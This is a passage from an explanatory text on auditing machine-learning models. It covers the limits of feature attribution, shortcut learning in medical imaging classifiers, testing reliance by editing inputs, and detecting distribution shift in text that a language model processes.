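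However, interventional values rely partly on implausible inputs. Half of the inputs used to calculate the token's value show a token without a shadow, and the model's answers on such scans have never been checked against labels. Some methods avoid this by averaging only over plausible inputs. In the two-clinic example, that would remove the inputs on which the models differ, so no method restricted to plausible inputs could tell the shadow model from the token model. A distribution shift can also make an implausible input common. A third clinic might send scans with a token but no shadow next year, so these inputs are worth testing, unlike impossible ones such as a negative patient age.

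### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a more general limit. They consider attribution methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its output for the baseline (or its average output over the baseline data).
- *Linearity*: if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

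SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up a model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

Suppose a model predicts risk from temperature alone. Its average prediction is 20%, and it predicts 50% for a patient at 38.5°C. Completeness requires the attribution for temperature to be +30 percentage points, whether predicted risk rises steadily with temperature or peaks at 38°C and then falls. A doctor therefore can't tell from this attribution whether a slightly higher temperature would raise the patient's predicted risk. If the model had predicted 20% for this patient, the attribution would have been zero, even though the model uses only temperature. By linearity, the same argument applies to models that add up the effects of many features.

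In the theorems, "random guessing" refers to answering yes-or-no questions like the doctor's. A decision rule uses the attributions to answer yes or no. Its sensitivity is the chance that it answers yes when yes is right, and its specificity is the chance that it answers no when no is right. Each is measured on the model where the rule does worst. Guessing yes at random 70% of the time gives a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which add up to 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks easily are, no rule based only on complete and linear attributions can get the sum above 100%.

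The result concerns the worst case, so attributions may still be informative about the models that people train in practice. It also doesn't apply to some restricted classes of model, such as linear ones. A linear model's attribution for a feature is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline, so an analyst who knows the model is linear can recover the slope whenever that distance isn't zero. A baseline very close to the input helps too. If the baseline is 38.4°C, completeness makes the score equal to the change in predicted risk between 38.4°C and 38.5°C, which is more or less what the doctor asked. The analyst is then in effect running the model twice, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend when they suggest deciding on the question and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it.

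*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, reaches a related result for rankings of correlated features. Suppose the hospital retrains its pneumonia model every month, and the new version sometimes uses the shadow and sometimes the token. A ranking of the two features must then change when the model does, be wrong about some versions, or treat the features as tied. The preprint proposes averaging the attributions of many retrained models, so that correlated features share the credit and the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/M for M models. But this average describes the retrained models as a group, so it may not show which feature the hospital's deployed model uses.

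### Baselines and disagreement

The choice of baseline can give a feature an attribution of zero even when the model uses it. We earlier compared the older patient with a raised marker to a younger patient with a normal marker, and age got 15 points and the marker 30. If the baseline is instead an older patient with a normal marker, age gets 0 and the marker 40. An auditor who used the second baseline might report that the model ignores age, even though it predicts twice the risk for older patients.

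In images the same thing happens pixel by pixel. For a baseline x′, the integrated-gradients score of pixel j is

(x_j − x′_j) × average slope for pixel j along the line from x′ to x.

If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the model's answer depends on that part of the image being dark.

Attribution methods often disagree about which features drove a prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They were concerned when the methods listed different top features, ranked them differently or gave a feature opposite signs, but not when only the sizes of the scores differed. One had seen a bankruptcy count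 towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, participants either fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Disagreement does not have to mean that one of the methods has malfunctioned. The interventional and conditional values in the two-clinic example are both correct calculations of different quantities. Nor is agreement good evidence that the methods are right. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete and linear and that always give zero to a feature the model never uses. For a smooth model, the score such a method gives to feature j is

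slope_j × (x_j − x′_j) + remainder.

If a further continuity condition holds, the largest possible remainder shrinks as the model gets closer to linear, and it is zero for a linear model. Two methods of this kind may therefore agree because they do nearly the same calculation. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual requirements are too restrictive. They keep only the linearity requirement and build attributions from very simple models, but the scores then depend on how the analyst chooses to score those models.

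### Heat maps of untrained networks

The best-known experimental challenge to feature attribution came from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that if a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. In one test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

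Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines the objects in an image without using a model.

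Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When the model's weights were randomised, the maps still showed a recognisable bird, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores remained similar. But the signs of the scores became scrambled, which anyone judging the maps by eye would have missed. The correlation between the signed maps from the original and randomised models fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

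The result of these tests can depend on the pictures used. In a picture of one bird on a plain background, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both outline the bird because there is nothing else to outline. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures. Its maps highlighted the right object for trained networks and looked different for random ones. A method's failure in 2018 may therefore have had as much to do with the pictures as with the method. Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, reports that its heat maps change substantially when the weights are randomised. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights in some way, but not that it picks out the features behind a prediction.

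### Planted shortcuts

A more direct test is to build a model with a known shortcut and see whether the attributions reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to images of other classes and checked that the model switched its prediction to the class that carried the signal in training more than 85% of the time. Normal models, trained for comparison, switched less than 10% of the time.

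They then scored how similar each heat map was to an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. A score of 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity, and a score above 0.75 means high similarity. The table shows the scores for images that contain the tag. The first number in each cell is for a model that relied on the tag, and the second is for a normal model that did not.

| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
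|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The methods highlight the tag nearly as much when the model doesn't rely on it as when it does. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the normal model. An engineer with a single model and a heat map that highlights the tag could not tell whether the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

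The images in the table all contain the tag. An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may only inspect images without one, and a heat map can't highlight something that isn't in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures. The network often mistook sheep without the patch for cows, and a Grad-CAM map of one such mistake did not reveal that the missing patch was the cause. Distribution shift often produces such failures because the shortcut that worked in training is absent from production.

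Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a model with a planted shortcut, the median answer was 4 without any explanation. With SmoothGrad heat maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The heat maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model.

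### Watermarks in 2026

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In a second version it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent.

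The networks trained on the first version had learned a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test data, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data. If attributions show what a network has learned, they should distinguish these two groups of networks.

Clark and colleagues found that attributions barely depended on whether a watermark had predicted the label in training. They applied five methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient version of SHAP, and measured the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever data the network had trained on. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the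 ratio, while whether it had predicted the label in training explained 2% to 3%. They conclude that the attributions mostly reflect salience, meaning how bright or sharply outlined a part of the picture is.

Reversing the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, did not change the pictures or the networks' accuracy. But the gradient version of SHAP now assigned the watermark less importance than the same area without it, while two of the other methods still assigned it more.

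Two details weaken the conclusion a little. The watermark received its highest scores in the networks trained without watermarks, but those scores were partly justified, because the watermark did disturb these networks' predictions: their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced test data. The researchers also discarded the signs of the scores. In the 2018 randomisation tests, the signs of the integrated gradients scores did change with the network's weights, so signed scores might separate the two groups of networks better. The study covers one standard type of network with default settings, and it does not establish whether the cats and dogs themselves received even more importance than the watermark.

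### Useful features that predict nothing

A model can also predict better by using a feature that is unrelated to the label. Suppose a laboratory machine overstates a patient's blood level by an offset that varies from day to day, and the hospital records both the reading and the offset. The best model subtracts the offset from the reading, even though the offset alone doesn't indicate who is ill. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor because it removes noise from another feature.

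Suppose the average patient has a level of 4 and the average offset is 0. A patient with a level of 5, tested on a day when the offset is 2, has a reading of 7. SHAP assigns +3 to the reading and −2 to the offset, which add up to the 1 point by which the patient's level exceeds the average. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reviews proofs and experiments in which many popular methods assign importance to suppressors. A high attribution therefore doesn't prove that a feature is associated with the label, let alone that it is a shortcut.

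If the machine then drifts and every offset rises by 3, each reading's attribution rises by 3, each offset's attribution falls by 3, and the predictions stay the same. A tool that monitors attribution drift could raise an alarm about both features, which the model does use and which have changed, even though the error rate hasn't. If an engineer mistook the offset for a shortcut and gave the model only the readings, the scores would be 3 points too high on average.

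### The case for using attributions

Most defenders of attribution would accept much of this criticism. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other methods for debugging and validating a model. On this view, a high attribution is a hypothesis that the engineer tests by changing the feature and running the model again. Accuracy alone won't supply such hypotheses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that validation and test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a model that relies on them can still score well.

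Recent work on shortcuts often has this two-stage form. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attributions to locate suspicious image regions, then masks those regions or suppresses the corresponding features inside the network. *UNMASK* (2026) starts with a candidate cue in text, such as a word usually associated with positive reviews, and looks at negative reviews that contain it. If the model labels these reviews positive significantly more often than negative reviews without the word, the paper then tests the cue with altered texts.

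Testing the features a heat map highlights catches false alarms but not misses. If the map highlights a harmless watermark, the engineer removes it, sees the same prediction and has lost only a few minutes. But the engineer would never have tested the blurred background or the absent patch, because the map didn't highlight them.

Several researchers have tried to make attributions better at finding shortcuts that nobody suspects. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some explanations may be effective for this. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) replaces inspecting single images with a statistical test on the whole dataset. It divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings of three models. This partly answers the objection about salience, because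 a bright watermark should raise the rank of its block for all three models, so a difference between the rankings has to come from the models. But the method needs suitable models for comparison, and a hospital that has bought one model may have no others.

Another response is to use simpler models. A linear model's attributions follow directly from its weights, which removes the problem that the impossibility theorems describe. Correlated features are still a problem, because retraining can move the weight from the shadow to the token without reducing accuracy on the reference data. Suppressors are also still a problem, because the model that subtracts the offset is itself linear.

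Attributions can also refer to concepts that people understand, such as "hospital tag", instead of single pixels. TCAV, for example, measures how much a network's prediction for a class depends on a concept that the user has defined with examples. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, it identified the models that relied on the tag or the stripes and raised no false alarms about the normal ones. Participants who had been warned about shortcuts and saw TCAV scores gave the flawed model a median rating of 2, and were the only group to reject it. TCAV can therefore distinguish a tag that the model uses from one that is only visible in the image. However, it did not detect the blur, and it can test only concepts that someone has already thought of.

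Attributions have sometimes helped researchers find real faults. In the most famous case, Lapuschkin and others (2019) studied a classifier of horses and cars. A heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark, and the researchers then found that the watermark was much more common in one class than in the other. But in tests by Clark and colleagues, the same attribution method with the same settings highlighted a watermark just as readily when it was uninformative about the class. The heat map was a good reason to inspect the photographs, but the count of watermarks in each class revealed the confounding.

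Attribution was better suited to Meta's search for corrupted features, described earlier. Engineers compared the same model's attributions across two periods, so a feature that always scored highly did not stand out. The ranking also only had to include a corrupted feature on a shortlist for an expert to investigate.

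## Testing what a model relies on by changing its inputs

A model relies on a property of its input if changing that property, while holding everything else fixed, changes the output. Let x be a scan and x′ the same scan with the metal token painted out. The model relies on the token in that scan if f(x′) differs from f(x), and the average size of the difference over many scans,

E|f(x′) − f(x)|,

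measures its reliance on the token in general.

A property can predict the label, or receive a high attribution, without the model relying on it. In the two-clinic example, the token predicted the label and received half the attribution under conditional Shapley values, but painting it out would not change the output of the model that used only the shadow.

Engineers should test both removing a feature and adding it. If either a shadow or a token is enough for the model, removing the token from a scan with both changes nothing, but adding one to a scan with neither changes the answer. If the model requires both, removing the token changes the answer, but adding one to a scan with neither changes nothing.

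### Equal test scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out reference data. The two clinics are an extreme case, because a model that uses the shadow and a model that uses the token both match every reference scan. The hospital may get either one, depending on the random seed, a number that determines things like a network's starting weights.

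To measure the effect, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed. The researchers then tested them on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on heavily altered versions:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
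| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs also did little to predict its accuracy on altered ones. Larger classifiers, first trained on a much bigger collection, were more accurate on every test, but their accuracy still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed. These networks are old now, but the limits of test data from the same source don't depend on a network's size.

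The copies can also differ in how much they rely on a particular cue. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of a language network to score how similar two sentences are. They had each copy compare "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. In one copy, the difference between the two scores closely followed the share of women in each profession, while in another the link was much weaker. Yet all the copies performed similarly on the test set, where their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings.

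A test of what a model relies on applies only to the copy the engineer tested, so a hospital that retrains its model every month has to repeat the test every month.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where using a shortcut improves accuracy on the reference data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which might have included information missing from the picture, so the most accurate model on those data would have to use them. Training more copies and choosing the best one would not help.

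### X-rays that give away the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

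The combined test's AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals the network was trained on. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from the NIH, so a network could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

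A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified over 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two training hospitals.

The fall to 0.815 doesn't mean that combining the hospitals had produced a worse model. Networks trained on the NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana. The combined test had overstated the network's ability to recognise pneumonia. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so all its figures are imprecise.)

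Zech and colleagues then retrained the network with the suspected cue balanced. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
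| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the network did better at those hospitals and worse in Indiana. When the rates were equal, it did about as well in both settings. This is good evidence that the difference in rates had led the network to use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

Balanced retraining shows how a cue affects the training procedure, but it produces new models, so it can't establish what a deployed model relies on. It also balances only the cues someone has thought of. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency-department ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). A model could still use that difference to predict pneumonia even if the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates.

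### Inserting and removing a cue

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to find out what the models had learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

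DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each of two X-ray datasets and tested them on both. One dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, collected largely from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The other came from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. The models' AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same sources as their training data, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset.

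A fall like this suggests a shortcut but doesn't identify it. Heat maps often highlighted laterality markers, the letters or tokens that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers tested whether these markers affected predictions by swapping them between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. On the negative image, the predicted chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. On the positive image, it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so other features of that image were enough for a confident positive prediction.

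Any crude edit might disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Almost none of these swaps changed the output as much as swapping the markers did. In another test, the researchers moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in COVID-positive images. The predicted chance of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 76,000 to nearly 1 in 100.

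If removing a cue doesn't change a model's output, the model may be using another cue that carries the same information. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays from the NIH into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Painting out the token would leave most of those regions intact.

Testing at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is related to COVID-19 at both, a model can rely on it without losing accuracy at the new hospital. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the remedy they recommend starts with collecting both positive and negative cases from each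 hospital in a study.

### Backgrounds and conflicting cues

To test whether a classifier relies on the background, an engineer can cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another. Pasting leaves visible edges that may also affect the result, so the comparison needs a control in which the object is pasted onto the same kind of background it came from. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of sheep in the original photographs, which show them on grass, 90% when they are pasted onto different grass, and 50% when they are pasted onto sand. The editing accounts for 5 points of the 45-point drop, and the change from grass to sand accounts for the other 40.

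Taking new photographs avoids editing but changes several things at once. ObjectNet, a collection that D'Amour and colleagues also used, shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. The settings and positions both differ from those in ImageNet, so this result can't show how much the background matters.

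A third approach uses unedited cases in which the cue and the label disagree, such as sick patients without a token and healthy patients with one. Imagine a model that is right on 95% of cases where the two agree and 40% of cases where they conflict. If 90% of the reference cases agree, its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%.

If the cue stops being informative and half the cases conflict, accuracy falls to 67.5%.

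The conflicting cases may matter most in practice. Zech and colleagues note that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube used to treat it. A model that relies on the tube could miss the condition in patients who arrive at an emergency department untreated.

Cases where the cue conflicts with the label can be hard to find. The dataset with 408 positive X-rays contained no conflicts between source and label. Conflicting cases may also be harder to classify for other reasons, since a patient without a chest tube may have a smaller lung collapse. An engineer who finds a low score on them should still edit the cue and check whether the answer changes.

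### Generated counterfactual images

Researchers now use image generators to test whether a model relies on features that can't be tested by pasting a patch onto an X-ray, such as an enlarged heart. The generator produces a *counterfactual* version of a scan, which shows how it would have looked if one thing about the patient or the equipment had been different.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds a disease to an existing chest X-ray from a written request. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images, and the researchers kept those six. They then took X-rays with no reported disease, added one finding at a time and ran four existing models on the results. Each added finding also changed the models' predictions for the other findings. Cooke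 and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another.

The edits may explain part of that result. For most of the other requested findings, an enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images, and for fluid in the lungs it appeared in 92%. If a request for a lung mass also produces a larger heart, a model that reports an enlarged heart is correct. A fair test has to compare the predictions with what radiologists see in the edited image, as Cooke and colleagues did when they assessed a model of their own.

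The researchers had trained that model on both real and edited X-rays. It relied less on the unrelated findings, and its AUC improved for five of the six diseases on outside data. But it tended to under-predict a disease when another was present, because each training edit had added only one disease.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, try to control more closely what an edit changes. Their generator, RadCF, turns random noise into an X-ray, given the patient's age and sex, the direction of the X-ray beam, and whether there is fluid around the lungs. It makes an edit in three steps:

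1. Run the generator backwards on the real scan to recover the noise that would have produced it. This noise stands for everything about the image that the listed attributes leave out.
2. Change one attribute, such as the direction of the beam.
3. Run the generator forwards with the same noise and the new attribute.

The researchers also check the edits. An edit that requests no change should return the original image, and so should an edit followed by its reversal. They use separate classifiers to detect the requested change and any unwanted ones. When Xing and colleagues changed the direction of the beam, these classifiers detected the new direction in 99.6% of images but the original fluid status in only 72.6%. The best of three rival methods preserved fluid status in 76.2%.

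Some of the mismatches may be mistakes by the checking classifiers. But if the edits do add or remove fluid, they are a poor test of whether a fluid detector relies on the direction of the beam, because the detector's output should change when the fluid does. Xing and colleagues report that their images could help detect and reduce shortcut learning in a classifier, but the quality of the images depends on how accurate the assumed causal relations between the attributes are.

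### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Developers now build many systems by adding a small component for each task to a general-purpose model trained on unlabelled data, so a shortcut in the shared model can reach many products. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that such shortcuts are widespread. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from the people around him. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found the same problem in models that flag unusual images. Every model it studied sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason, and combining several models reduced the problem.

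Both works identified the shortcuts by attribution, so testing with edited inputs would be a useful further check. An engineer can run the shared model on a scan with and without a token and compare the internal numbers it passes on. If they match, no product that depends only on those numbers can respond to the token. If they differ, each product needs its own test, because the component it adds to the shared model may not respond to the difference.

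### Searching for groups of failures

All these edits require somebody to suspect a cue first. *Slice discovery* algorithms search for possible cues automatically. They take a model and a set of labelled images, and represent each image as a list of numbers so that similar images lie close together. They then cluster the images, taking into account which ones the model got wrong, and return the clusters with many errors. A person looks through a cluster and describes what its images have in common, for example "stop signs in snow".

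Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these descriptions are correct. They trained a network to recognise objects in photographs, then had 15 computer science students each describe 12 groups of up to 20 images. The groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, or were random samples of the network's errors. The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was more than 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

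| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 51% were correct. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

A clear common theme did not make a description more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the algorithms' groups. The stop-sign example shows why. Suppose a network misses 30% of stop signs, whether or not there is snow. An algorithm that gathers the missed signs in snow will still return a group with a clear theme and a 100% error rate, because the group leaves out the snowy signs that the network recognised.

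The three students who described each group also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups, and for 30% each gave a different one. The students had no special knowledge of the photographs, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better, but the study is still good reason to check any description on new cases before acting on it.

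Even a correct description only identifies where the model fails. In one group, all three students wrote that the network missed broccoli on pizza. The cause could be the pizza, the small size of the pieces or the melted cheese covering them, and an engineer would have to edit each separately to find out which.

### Restoring the old value

A model can rely on a cue that has changed and still be failing for another reason. Suppose again that the first clinic stops using tokens just as a new strain arrives, but this time the model does rely on the tokens. The error rate rises from 8% to 12%, and the missing tokens could account for all, some or none of the increase.

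To find out, the engineer can restore the old value of the cue on the failing production scans and see whether the errors disappear. This requires labels for recent cases. The engineer should also restore the cue on scans that the model got right, because an edit that changes answers at random will correct some errors while creating others. With 1,000 labelled scans, of which the model got 120 wrong, the results might look like this:

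| Edit | Errors corrected | New errors | Error rate after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens restored, if their removal caused the rise | 50 | 10 | 8% |
| Tokens restored, if the strain caused the rise | 15 | 14 | 11.9% |
| Random patch of the same size | 12 | 12 | 12% |

If the strain caused the rise in errors, restoring the tokens still changes 29 answers. In that case, the model does rely on the tokens, but removing them did not cause the extra errors.

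The engineer has to restore the tokens by the clinic's old rule, which put one on every scan taken there, whatever the diagnosis. If tokens were added only to the scans of patients who turned out to have pneumonia, they would encode the diagnosis, and the errors would disappear even if the missing tokens had never caused any.

The test works best when the old value is known and easy to put back. Decker and colleagues could repair damaged pixels exactly because they had the undamaged images. A hospital can restore a white-cell count that its software dropped if the laboratory still has the number. But restoring the old mix of ages by editing records would mean making individual patients younger, and their blood values and scans would have to change too. Reweighting the cases is more practical there.

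When two changes interact, undoing one shows how much that lowers the error rate, but not what share of the original increase that change caused. The hospital might also choose a different remedy, even if restoring the tokens brings the error rate back to 8%. The clinic could start using the tokens again, but the model would still depend on them and could fail at the next clinic that has none.

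## Language models, whose inputs are open-ended text

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the made-up hospital rents one from an outside provider to draft replies to patients' messages. The model's input, or prompt, contains the hospital's standing instructions (the system prompt), the patient's message, and sometimes documents or results from other software, such as a list of free appointments. This input has no columns on which to run KS tests, so the analyst has to decide which properties of a message to measure, such as its topic, tone, length or language.

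Replies are hard to compare too, since two quite different ones may both be good. *Beyond One Output* (2026), which reports on how people judge sets of model outputs, describes a participant who asked for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always Joe and the dog always Fido, and the participant wondered whether that made the stories similar. There was no agreed measure of similarity, and people just read the outputs, from a handful to hundreds, until they had an impression.

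The model also picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If a prompt produces an acceptable reply 80% of the time, two runs will produce one acceptable reply and one unacceptable reply about 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The provider may also change the model without telling the hospital.

Naveed and colleagues recommend judging the search and the writing separately when a system looks up documents before answering. Otherwise, it can be unclear whether a poor reply came from a missing document, an irrelevant one, or a good one that the model used badly.

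### Describing how two collections of text differ

The usual first step is to use an embedding model to convert each message into a list of several hundred numbers, so that messages with similar meanings are placed close together. The analyst can then apply MMD or a domain classifier as before, or sort the messages into clusters and check whether each cluster's share has changed. If one cluster grows from 10% of messages to 25%, somebody still has to read the messages in it to find out what they are about.

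Another option is to count properties chosen in advance. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compares human- and machine-written texts on properties such as formal language, neutral tone and technical references. The results are easy to read, but they cover only those properties.

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) introduced a method that needs no list. A language model reads samples from both collections and proposes descriptions that are true more often of one than of the other. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, extended it by telling the model what the analyst wants to know. Their system works in three steps:

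1. Give a model samples from each collection along with the goal, and ask for possible differences. Repeat with other samples until there are 60 candidates.
2. Have another model judge whether each candidate description is true of each text.
3. Keep the candidates for which the gap between the collections is statistically significant.

The size of the gap for a description h is its validity,

V(h) = (average truth of h in collection A) − (average truth of h in collection B).

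If 30% of this month's messages mention the cost of a drug, up from 12% last year, V is the difference, 0.18. With 60 candidates, some will fit the first samples by luck, so people should check the remaining candidates on texts the system has not seen.

To measure accuracy, Zhong and colleagues built 300 pairs of collections that differed in two known ways. One difference was relevant to the goal, such as sport against art, and the other was a more obvious distraction, such as English against French. With GPT-4 proposing the candidates, the system named the right difference this often:

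| | Candidates tested | Candidates not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Goal stated | 27% | 8% |
| No goal stated | 15% | 5% |

Testing the candidates helped more than stating the goal, but even the full system was usually wrong. Newer models would probably do better. The automatic test also exaggerated the differences between collections. In all five examples in the main text, the model estimated a larger gap than human raters did. For airline reviews that mentioned a lack of legroom, the model estimated a gap of 0.38 and human raters estimated 0.16.

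A correct description still doesn't explain why the texts differ. Messages might mention cost more often because prices have risen, or because the hospital has added a billing link to its message page.

### Replaying fixed prompts

When replies get worse, the hospital needs to know whether the messages have changed or the model has. Let π(x) be the share of prompts equal to x, and P(y|x) the chance that the system answers x with y. The replies that patients receive have the distribution

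P(y) = Σ_x π(x) P(y|x).

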